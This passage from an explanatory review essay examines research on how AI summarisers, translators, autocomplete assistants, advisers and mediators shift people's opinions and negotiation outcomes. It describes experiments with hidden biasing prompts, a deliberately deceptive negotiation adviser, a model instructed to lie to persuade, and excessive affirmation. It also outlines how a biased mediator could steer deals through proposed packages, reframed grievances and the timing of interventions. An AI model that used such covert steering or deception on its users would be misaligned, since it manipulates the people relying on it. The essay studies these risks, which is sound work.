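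The baker's Friday deadline was this kind of fact. If models treat the conditions of an offer as they treat the caveats of a quarterly report, their summaries will tend to make offers look simpler and more final than they are.

This comparison needs care for two reasons. Cutting a document to 4% of its length is severe, and a summary of a one-page letter can keep far more. The readers in the experiment were also models, not investors. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Alessa and colleagues in which text from language models shifted people's purchase decisions, so people are probably affected too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

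Telling the model to keep the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point, in a summary of the same length, cut the flips on quarterly reports from 31.5% to 21.2%. Producing two summaries with different models and checking their disagreements against the original brought this down to 19.5%. Some summarisers also leaned towards good news and others towards bad. Two delegations that summarise the same draft with different tools might therefore arrive with different ideas of what it offers, and each might suspect the other of misreading it.

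Routine quality checks may be designed to ignore this kind of loss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a model that its developers used to check AI-written medical notes against consultation transcripts. They include an instruction not to flag information missing from the note.

### Politeness, obligation and one article

Translation raises a harder problem, because an accurate translation of the words may not affect the reader as the original would. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) examined GPT-4.5's Japanese translations of English workplace emails containing requests, refusals or disagreements. The prompts were a plain instruction to translate, one that described the recipient, and one that gave guidance on Japanese conventions.

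The English writers sometimes thanked their supervisor in advance for agreeing. The plain translation kept these thanks, but the translations made with the two fuller instructions left them out. The Japanese versions also opened with apologies that were in none of the originals.

Both changes suit Japanese custom, and without them the email might seem ruder to the recipient than the sender intended, so in that sense the adapted version could be the more faithful one. But thanking someone in advance also puts pressure on them, which the sender may have wanted. And if a supplier and a customer are arguing about who caused a delay, an apology the supplier never wrote can look like an admission of fault. A sender who cannot read Japanese and does not know the apology was added cannot weigh any of this.

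Language models are also likely to make mistakes with words of obligation. In agreements, "shall" usually binds a party, "should" only recommends and "may" permits. All three can sound natural in the same sentence, but swapping one for another in a treaty could change what a state has promised to do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compared such words in stories that people and GPT-4o wrote from the same prompts. In one pair, the human characters say "have to" and "can't", while the model's version uses the calmer "need to". Because these were stories rather than translations, the comparison shows only that a model can use such verbs differently from a person.

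Few people can catch such changes in some of the places where they matter most. Fewer than 500 people in the British armed forces had at least a professional working command of a foreign language in 2016, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026).

A much smaller change than any of these can affect a negotiation for decades. The United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 242 in November 1967, five months after Israel captured territory from Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War. The English text calls for "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". It has no article before "territories", so it does not settle whether Israel must leave all of them or only some. The French text has "des territoires occupés", where "des" combines "de" and "les". The natural reading is "from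 *the* occupied territories", which suggests all of them.

Israel has relied on the English wording. Arab governments have pointed to the French wording and to the resolution's preamble, which rejects the acquisition of territory by war. No machine was involved, and the omission in the English was deliberate, since its British drafters resisted requests to write "all the territories".

Most of the measures in these experiments would not detect the difference between the two texts. Both call for withdrawal, so they would get the same stance score on a five-point scale. They are equally polite, and neither omits a condition. But a model that translates the English into French has to choose between "de territoires" and "des territoires", and a model that polishes the English may well insert "the" to make the sentence read more smoothly. The vagueness helped all fifteen members of the Council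 vote for the same text, so an assistant that removed it during drafting could have lost the resolution some of those votes.

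## Can suggested wording change what the writer thinks?

The café owner who approved his assistant's added claim about oven prices may come to believe it. He might then refuse to pay €8,000, even though buying elsewhere would cost him €1,000 more.

Researchers have tested for this kind of effect using assistants that suggest the next words as a person types. In the three main experiments, they randomly assigned about 4,000 people to write with or without a biased assistant. Participants wrote about public issues, not offers, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of its likely size in a negotiation.

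### An assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

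One group received suggestions arguing that social media is good, and another received suggestions arguing that it is bad. The researchers did not retrain the model to do this. Instead, before each request, the software added a hidden line to the participant's text asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). When participants argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions tended to agree with them, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Independent judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

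The assistant had a large effect on the posts and a smaller one on the writers' opinions. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), while opinions moved by 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

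Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the fastest writers produced the most slanted posts. But posts by people who took four to six minutes also shifted, by 0.34 standard deviations.

Nobody recorded the participants' opinions before the experiment, and reading the same arguments on a page might have changed those opinions just as much.

### Separating the writing from the reading

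Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues, including Jakesch, addressed both gaps in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before starting. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose.

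People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone, which is about an eighth of the distance between "no" and "yes". An average shift of this size could mean that half the group moved one step and the other half did not move. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so easier recall of the biased information cannot fully explain the shift, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

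The other experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant used GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

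This time the researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. Dolan reports that people with the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group did not. The result is therefore unlikely to come from chance differences between the groups, and it isn't limited to subjects people have no firm opinion about.

Roughly 30% of the assisted participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants were not randomly assigned to accept nothing. However, Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused every suggestion should have ended up further from the assistant's position than average, and the comparison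 probably understates how far they moved.

### How a suggestion enters a text

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they had written about social media with a similar biased assistant. The interviewer replayed each session, paused wherever a suggestion had appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking.

People often pause to think, and the suggestions appeared during those pauses. One participant had stopped to compose his next thought and ended up reading a suggested sentence instead. Many of the writers began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought about the subject.

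The writers did not need to agree much with a suggestion to accept it. Some accepted any sentence that did not contradict what they had already written, and several admired the prose. One thought the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic. After a few suggestions that seemed fine, some began pressing the tab key to accept new ones without reading them to the end.

Then they personalized the text by shortening it, changing words and adding examples from their lives. These edits mostly kept the underlying idea. One person deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that overall, social media is good for society. This weakened the claim, but it still came from the assistant.

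The participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or rewrite any suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong", and ended up writing about fake news and harassment. The participants had no say in which ideas the assistant showed them. The baker is in the same position when her adviser lists three options and leaves out delivery.

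To test this on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues reanalysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, 462 of which were unassisted. They sorted the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the person wrote about it by 3.97. A topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of posts would then appear in about 50%. When the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65, which would take the same topic from 20% to about 29%.

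These two figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued what people had just typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would have received more suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the software assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

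The assistant also saved little time. It supplied about 31% of the average post, but people finished only about 7.5% sooner. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of a roughly four-minute session evaluating suggestions.

### Why the writer's opinion might move

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments were not designed to identify the cause, and she mentioned several candidates.

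One possible explanation is self-persuasion. People who argue for a position tend to move towards it, even if they did not hold it at first. They may dislike the conflict between what they wrote and what they believe, and adjust the belief (cognitive dissonance). Or, if they were unsure, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote (self-perception). The weaker effect of the fixed list fits this explanation, since reading a list involves the writer less than working its arguments into an essay. The people who accepted nothing fit it less well, although they may still have written about the assistant's topics in their own words. Any shift towards the assistant's position among people who wrote counterarguments, as two of the 19 interviewees did, is harder to explain, because self-persuasion should have pushed them away from it.

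Another possible explanation is attention. A suggestion about cruel punishment may still be on the person's mind when they answer the survey. Reading alone can shift attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a 2025 experiment on search results, people who read slanted summaries moved towards the summaries' position without writing an essay. Summaries at the top of the page had a larger effect than those in the middle. If attention were the whole explanation, though, the fixed list should have worked about as well as the assistant. The comparison is imperfect because participants read the list once before writing, while the suggestions reappeared at every pause, so the assistant may have held their attention for longer.

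Suggestions may also have more influence when people read them before having an idea of their own, because they have nothing to compare them with. The interviews support this, and so does the 2023 experiment, in which the groups' posts differed from the first sentence onward and the gap did not widen much afterwards. The gap should have grown if the assistant had convinced people one argument at a time. But having stated an opinion weeks earlier did not protect people in the second Williams-Ceci experiment. Working out their reasons just before writing might protect them, but none of these experiments tested that. Mor Naaman, who took part in all three research projects on co-writing, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

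These explanations are compatible, but they call for different precautions. If the act of writing persuades the writer, a negotiator could make the decision herself but let a colleague draft the arguments. If attention matters more, a list of opposing considerations next to the draft might help her weigh both sides. If the order matters, she should make her notes before opening the assistant, which takes little effort.

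### Noticing the bias, and being warned about it

Most participants did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants who shared the opinion in the suggestions, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Science News reports that about three-quarters of the assisted participants in the Williams-Ceci experiments called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and Dolan reports that most denied the assistant had influenced them.

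Memory may not help writers much in noticing a change either. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had believed before the discussion, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some participants may have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to the assistant's. A negotiator trying to recall whether she has changed her mind could make the same mistake, so a dated note of her earlier position is a better check than her memory.

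In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Accounts of the warning differ. Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would be easy to ignore. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman says the researchers told people that the AI would be, or had been, biased. Neither account mentions a warning that named the direction of the bias. A buyer warned only that a tool may be biased wouldn't know to discount suggestions that favour sellers.

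Röttger and colleagues' pop-up warnings also failed, though they were trying to make people edit AI text more. Two other approaches have changed how people use suggestions:

- Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, showed some of their 149 Indian and American participants a chart of an AI's answers to questions about social values, trust, security and religion. Those who saw it took on average 20% less of their essays from the AI. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart seems to have made people write more themselves rather than filter out a particular bias.
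- Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students revision suggestions for a data analysis proposal, half of them deliberately flawed. Having to write a reason for each decision cut acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%, and students accepted sound ones about as often as before. Many of the reasons were superficial.

Both studies measured which suggestions people accepted, but not what they believed afterwards. Opinions have shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, so a company that makes its staff justify every suggestion may get better letters without preventing the suggestions from changing what its staff think.

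### Would it happen to a negotiator?

A negotiator often argues for a position that her government or employer has chosen. If arguing for a position makes people believe in it, she will persuade herself with or without an assistant, and her employer may not mind. She is also unlikely to shift a reservation point that her ministry has set in writing. But she still has to judge how reasonable the other side's request is, which of two concessions would do less harm, and what to recommend in her report home. An assistant that supplies her arguments could affect these judgements, and her report may then influence her next instructions.

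The experiment closest to a business decision is Liu, Lee and Bai's *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (2026), in which 672 people wrote evaluations of two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John". The AI assistant's short suggestions for Jennifer emphasised stereotypically male traits (such as being analytical), stereotypically female traits (such as being supportive) or neutral traits. Its suggestions for John were always neutral. The male-trait wording led participants to rate Jennifer as more competent, choose her as the leader and offer her a higher salary, though they were also less willing to work with her.

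A purchasing manager who writes up supplier bids before negotiating does something similar. If her AI assistant tends to call one bidder "dependable" and another "flexible", the wording might change how much she is willing to pay each of them. The comparison is limited because the applicants in the study were fictional and the participants did not have to pay the salaries.

Expertise may help writers resist suggested wording. One of the 19 people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed was a trained writer. The suggestions rarely matched what he wanted to say, so he began typing fast enough to keep them from appearing. Another participant noticed the suggestions' positive slant and argued against it, but still spent part of the essay answering points that the assistant had raised. These two cases are weak evidence. A negotiator who knows a subject thoroughly will have more ideas of her own before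 a suggestion appears, but she may be tired after drafting many other clauses and working in an area that a colleague usually handles.

Reviewers can correct a draft more easily than they can correct its author's opinion. A colleague will probably object if the draft argues for the other side, but may not notice that the author has left out the delivery date because they no longer care about it. Reviewers also start from a finished text, so, like the interviewees, they judge someone else's ideas before forming their own.

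Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Jakesch and colleagues paid theirs $1.50 and deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. A negotiator has more reason to be careful and will soon hear the other side's case, which probably reduces the effect. The assistants were also far more one-sided than an ordinary commercial product is likely to be. But negotiators often ask for whole paragraphs, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studied single-word suggestions, cites earlier work in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

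Searches found no co-writing experiments that involved professional negotiators, repeated use over weeks, or a later check on opinions. The nearest follow-up is in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), where the moral judgements of 47 people, mostly in their early twenties, were still different 14 to 16 days after they talked to a chatbot. But that sample is small, and talking to a chatbot that argues is not the same as accepting suggestions while writing.

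Even a brief shift in the writer's views could affect a live negotiation, where the next counter-offer may be due within the hour. Over months of use, people might learn an assistant's habits and discount them. They might also come to trust it more, as some of the interviewees did within a few sentences.

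## What happens when AI advises negotiators or mediates between them?

An AI adviser can change what a negotiator offers, and a mediator can change which deals both sides think are possible. Most experiments on AI in these roles have tested whether it helps people reach better deals. The results are also relevant to manipulation, because an AI that improves people's deals could probably worsen them too, and one that people ignore can do little harm.

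### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain et al., 2026) compared three ways of giving people the same AI help. Its 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with coloured chips worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knows what they are worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players receive a bonus based on the value they gained.

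Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The adviser recommended a move and gave a reason, and the player could change it. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could choose on each turn whether to use the help, and their opponents could not see whether they had.

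Zhu and colleagues measured a group's success as its total gain divided by the largest possible gain in that game. Human-only groups in an earlier study reached .537. The table gives intention-to-treat estimates, which compare all the groups that had access to a kind of help, whether or not the players used it, with the human-only groups. The last column gives the share of participants who would choose that kind of help again, and 21% wanted none.

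| Help available | Change in group success | Standard error | p-value | p-value after correction | Would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +.006 | .040 | .888 | 1.000 | 44% |
| Coach | +.026 | .040 | .506 | 1.000 | 15% |
| Delegate | +.084 | .040 | .033 | .100 | 19% |

The delegate's result is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers ran three tests, which raised the chance of a false positive. The Holm–Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, which takes the delegate's from .033 to about .10, above the usual limit of .05. The abstract's claim that groups "significantly" increased their gains with delegates is therefore too strong. The comparison is also weaker because the human-only groups came from the earlier study and were not part of the random assignment, although Zhu and colleagues matched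 the recruitment, pay and interface.

The researchers attribute the adviser's poor results to a "human filter", meaning that people ignored or weakened good advice. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After reading the coach's feedback, only about 30% of players revised an offer, and players kept 96% of their decisions to accept or decline.

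The trade figures fit this explanation badly. Trades that began with AI help were about as numerous and as valuable in the adviser games (158 trades, with an average joint gain of 3.20) as in the delegate games (160 trades, averaging 3.29). The games differed mainly in the trades that people proposed without help (157 trades averaging 2.68 in the adviser games, and 186 averaging 3.11 in the delegate games). These unaided trades account for almost nine-tenths of the difference in total gains (the number of trades multiplied by their average gain). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' good offers improved everyone else's, but they concede that skilled bargainers may have preferred to propose trades without help when the alternative was a delegate.

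Players sent 71% of the recommended offers unchanged, which is a more useful figure for judging the risk from a biased adviser. They asked for a recommendation on about 55% of their offers, so the model had written roughly two in five of the offers made in those games. Players had only 60 seconds a turn, and waiting for the model took about ten of those, so a professional with a day to reply would presumably check more. But several players said they liked the adviser because it left them in control. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed had likewise felt in control of essays full of borrowed ideas.

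### Executives who prepared with a chatbot

*When AI Joins the Table*, a study by Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, found much larger effects among experienced negotiators. The experiment ran between May and November 2024 with 120 senior executives on business-school courses. They negotiated over specialised law books that a law firm was selling because it was splitting in two. The exercise included a 2.5-hour training session on using language models in negotiation, an hour of preparation in separate rooms, and 35 minutes of talks. Executives with AI support used it during the preparation and in one three-minute break, so the model advised them but did not write to the other side.

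When only one side had a model, buyers with the model got 48.2% better deals and sellers with it got 40.6% better outcomes "compared to their counterparts". When both sides had one, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

These striking numbers come from a small experiment, in which Rana ran each of the four combinations 15 times. His published description gives percentages without margins of error, and "counterparts" could mean either the opponents across the table or unassisted executives in the same role. The size of a percentage gain also depends on the exercise. In the oven sale, discovering the delivery term raises the joint gain by only 10%, because there is little else to discover. Rana chose a case with many issues that the parties could combine creatively, which gives a brainstorming tool many options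 to suggest.

Rana's accounts of what changed in the talks are also inconsistent. In his podcast, AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *The Future of Negotiation*, he says that the parties achieved their gains despite sharing less information. But in the summary he reads out later in the same episode, and in his data record, information sharing rises by 28.7%. He also promotes an AI negotiation business, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable.

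Even if the true gains were a quarter of those reported, they would be worth having and would make the choice of adviser matter. The executives received all of the advice in private, most of it before the talks began, so their opponents could not check it.

### An adviser that works against its user

We found only one experiment with a deliberately harmful negotiation adviser, a master's thesis titled *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations* (Voo, 2025). In it, 43 people role-played a corporate negotiation using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some negotiated directly with the model, which played a senior human-resources manager. The others negotiated in pairs, and each person had an AI assistant. One assistant in each pair gave honest help, while the other seemed helpful but gave advice that would damage its user's position.

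People with the harmful assistant were significantly less successful. Voo's abstract says they "consistently failed" to detect the deception, though the introduction says only that they "often" failed.

The thesis is very weak evidence on its own because so few people received the bad advice. Voo reports that 95.7% of the direct negotiations with the model ended in agreement, which matches 22 out of 23. That would leave 20 people in pairs, ten of them with the harmful assistant. Even if none of the ten noticed anything, the true rate of noticing could be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would still miss it about one time in twenty (.74¹⁰ ≈ .05). Each person with a harmful assistant also faced someone with a good one, so part of the disadvantage may have come from the opponent's better advice. Separating the effects of the harmful and good advice would require some pairs in which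 a person with a harmful assistant faced someone with no assistant, others in which neither person had one, and far more participants.

The finding is still plausible. Zhu and colleagues' players sent most recommended offers unchanged, and most people in the co-writing experiments thought one-sided suggestions were balanced. Making an adviser harmful is also easy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied questions with correct answers, not negotiations, and used less than a page of instructions and no retraining. The instructions told the model to argue for a given answer whether or not it was right, to build rapport, and to lie if that made its case more persuasive.

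A person who doubts such an answer can look it up, but the baker can't check her adviser that way when it recommends accepting €7,000 and leaves out delivery, because nothing it told her was false. Voo's result therefore probably understates how hard it would be to catch a subtle adviser, at least for a user with no colleague to consult.

### Mediating a quarrel over a jersey

Both sides can at least see what an AI mediator proposes in the shared conversation. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested one in a simulated dispute between a buyer and an online seller. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey for his sick nephew, and the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, both reviews, and who apologises.

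In all 164 disputes, a person played the seller and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, a human mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were crowd workers without special training. In the AI-mediated disputes, one model rated the need for intervention from one to ten after every message, and a larger model, GPT-5, wrote an intervention whenever the rating was above seven. The mediators could see how much each side valued each issue.

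Fewer disputes collapsed with the AI mediator, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The sellers walked away or were left without a deal in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator.

The AI mediator did calm people down. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from .24 before an intervention to .18 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators produced no significant change. Mediators tend to step in when anger peaks, and it might have faded anyway. To check for this, Hale and Gratch marked the points in the unmediated disputes where the model would have intervened, and they found no significant drop after those points. However, the emotion scores came from another language model, and they matched human ratings moderately well for anger (a correlation of .58) but hardly at all for sadness (.10) or fear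 (.03).

To see whether the mediator helped the parties find good trades, the researchers needed to know how much there was to find. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues, and the AI buyer had a fixed division. If the lists *b* and *s* hold the buyer's and the seller's points, the integrative potential is

IP = 1 − (*b* · *s*) / (‖*b*‖ ‖*s*‖),

which is near 0 when both care about the same things in the same proportions and rises as their priorities differ. The buyer gave 57 points to the refund, 14 to keeping his own review, 16 to removing the seller's and 13 to an apology. The sellers' average points for the matching issues were 38.9, 30.3, 15.7 and 15.1. Putting those averages into the formula gives only .08, because both sides cared most about the refund. A seller who put 70 points on removing the buyer's review and 10 on each of the other issues would bring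 it to .59. That seller could grant a full refund in return for the removal, which would be worth 57 points to the buyer and 70 to the seller. Refusing the refund and leaving the review up would give them 14 and 10.

Disputants with the AI mediator gained more from high potential than those with a human mediator, but the difference narrowly missed significance for joint gains (p = .056). It was significant for the sellers' own points (p = .04) but not for the buyers' (p = .16). The stated priorities are also an unreliable measure, since the sellers' rankings before and after the dispute correlated only moderately (.58). Some sellers may have answered carelessly, and others may have changed their minds during the dispute, perhaps because of something the mediator wrote.

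The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in their suggestions. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for the humans. Its suggestions were also more specific. The humans typically told the two sides that both would have to compromise, while the AI proposed packages, such as a short apology from the buyer in exchange for a removed review and 20% store credit.

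These results come from disputes between one human and one machine, with a bonus of a few dollars at stake. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that professional mediators would have been a harder comparison, and a professional would be unlikely to stop at saying "both sides must compromise". Two human disputants might also be less receptive to packages than GPT-4o is.

An earlier study by the same group, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026), had broadly similar results. The researchers showed 106 people a dispute with one intervention by a novice and one by GPT-4, without revealing which was which, and 71 preferred the model's. They then collected 98 disputes between two people with a novice human mediator. Outcomes were better when the mediator behaved more like a language model would have. The mediator's behaviour may not have caused the better outcomes,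 because disputes that were easier to resolve may also have been easier to mediate sensibly.

### Preparation that hardened positions

Mediators often talk to each party alone before bringing them together. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system for this stage and compared it with professional mediators. Thirty-eight students, 20 with the system and 18 with a professional mediator, prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. In the system's conversations, one model inferred the student's priorities, a second asked questions, and a third checked every message before the student saw it. A fourth wrote a report for the human mediator who would run the joint meeting.

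After about ten minutes, students in both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident of a good outcome. The system estimated the students' preferences with about a third less error than the professionals did. But 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals', and some students called the system "too positive".

Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues slightly more important afterward (+0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a person rated them less important (−0.36). The groups were small, so the difference is only suggestive, but it would be a problem for a tool meant to prepare people for compromise. A private adviser that keeps telling a negotiator her demands are reasonable may make her less willing to compromise, even if nobody intends it.

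The model that checked the messages did not prevent this. It rejected only 2.6% of them, since each affirming reply looked acceptable by itself and the problem was their number. Bergen and Kraus then instructed the system to challenge vague answers and the checker to watch for excessive affirmation. In a second study with 22 students, affirmation dropped to 17%. The gain in trust was no longer significant, though a sample that small may miss a real gain. The second study's results omit the students' importance ratings, so it is unclear whether the new instructions also kept positions from hardening.

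The study measured how prepared the students felt, and none of them went on to negotiate. Feeling prepared may have little to do with the deals they would have reached.

### Agreement on a statement

A better-known system, the Habermas Machine, helps groups agree on opinions. Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People discuss a social or political issue, and language models write several statements that the whole group might endorse. As Bergen and Kraus explain, another model then predicts how each member would rate each statement and ranks the statements by those predictions. According to Hale and colleagues, groups that used the system found common ground more often than groups with human mediators.

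This is good evidence that a model can write text that people with different views will accept, but weaker evidence about deals. Members of a discussion group give nothing up when they endorse a statement, whereas a government that signs a text has to carry it out. A statement can also win broad approval by being vague. Diplomats may want that in a resolution, as with the missing "the" before "territories" in Resolution 242, but two companies that approve a vague delivery clause still have to settle their disagreement later.

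The ranking step also poses a problem, because a statement can win high approval without representing the group fairly. Suppose two candidate statements would please everyone about equally, but one leans towards the employers and the other towards the union. Whoever adjusts the ranking can choose between them, and both sides will still report that they are satisfied.

Later work has not always measured success in ways that would reveal this. Bergen and Kraus cite a 2025 comparison by Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles of several models as facilitators of group discussions, in which ChatGPT 4.0 was best at bringing participants' opinions into line with the proposals it generated. A facilitator that pushed people towards its own preferred outcome would also do well on that measure. To distinguish this from helping a group find agreement, researchers would need to record what each participant wanted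 beforehand and check whose wishes the final text left out.

### How helpful moves could serve a biased mediator

The AI mediator in the jersey dispute helped by proposing packages, restating grievances and calming people. A mediator that favoured one side would use the same methods.

A mediator can favour one side through the package it proposes. Suppose the seller puts 70 of 100 points on removing the bad review. A fair mediator might propose a full refund in return for the removal, which gives the buyer 57 points and the seller 70. A mediator that favoured the seller could propose a partial refund instead, which gives the buyer 28.5 points and the seller 75. Both parties might accept either package, because walking away gives each of them nothing. The biased proposal leaves the buyer 28.5 points worse off and the seller only 5 points better off, but the buyer would see only a reasonable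 compromise that ended an unpleasant argument.

A package proposed by an AI mediator can also add a cost that the parties weren't discussing. Hale and Gratch print two examples of their mediator's trade-off messages, and both include the option of a full refund "with Buyer covering return shipping". Shipping was not one of the issues in dispute and the experiment did not score it, so readers can't tell from the published results whether the mediator usually charged it to the buyer. Two examples are far too few to show bias, especially since the mediator also offered the buyer store credit and many shops do make customers pay for returns. Still, a default like this could shift costs to buyers in thousands of disputes without appearing in any measure of joint gains.

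A mediator who restates a grievance decides what the parties will bargain over. One seller in the experiment complained that the buyer had posted a bad review without first contacting the shop. A mediator could restate this as a request for an apology, a corrected review or compensation. All three are fair readings, but they lead to different settlements, and an angry person may accept the first restatement that sounds sympathetic.

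Calming negotiators can also put one side at a disadvantage. Hale and Gratch note that in ordinary deal-making, as opposed to disputes, a show of anger can win concessions. A mediator that soothes the supplier whenever he gets angry, but lets the customer rage, takes that tactic away from the supplier alone. It could do this through the timing of its interventions. The mediator in the experiment intervened when its rating of a message exceeded seven, so a model that rated one side's rudeness a little higher would interrupt that side more often, and each interruption would look justified.

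A mediator who sees both parties' priorities, as in this experiment, also knows roughly how far each can be pushed. Bergen and Kraus's system inferred preferences more accurately than professionals did. It keeps each party's conversation separate but sends its reports to the person who will mediate between them. Bergen and Kraus acknowledge that a summary could misrepresent what a party wants.

Human mediators have long had all of these powers too, but professional rules, reputation and the parties' freedom to refuse a deal restrain them. Disputants in the experiment often refused, and about half of the disputes ended without a deal. But refusing protects a party only from terms worse than walking away. In the example, it would not recover the buyer's 28.5 points, though formal models suggest some limits on how far a known bias could shift an agreement. Hale and Gratch did not instruct their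 mediator to favour anyone, so how well such steering would work on people remains untested.

### When both sides delegate

If both parties let software negotiate for them, the deal may be done before any human reads a proposal. AI systems have begun negotiating legal contracts with one another, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of negotiation instruction. In the same tests, models differed in how much they deceived, how accurately they calculated and how well they followed instructions, but the final deals did not reveal these differences.

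One weakness would make AI delegates easy to steer. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate car sales with each other over ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and interior. Each model received a private list of randomly drawn weights for how important each term was to its side. In some negotiations, one or both models also received a summary of the other side's priorities.

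In the 123 agreements over sedans, the final price was strongly related to the first price that anyone proposed, but only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. If the models had bargained sensibly, a seller that cared greatly about price should have obtained a higher one, perhaps by giving way on the warranty.

The models' written reasoning showed that they usually identified the other side's priorities early and correctly but made little use of this knowledge. When sellers were given the buyer's priorities, their average score fell from .446 to .402, while the buyers' average rose from .650 to .719. On this scale, 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. The informed sellers tended to grant what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. Requiring both models to name a concession and a demand before every offer did not make the deals more efficient,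 and it raised the share of failed negotiations between informed models from 13% to 20%.

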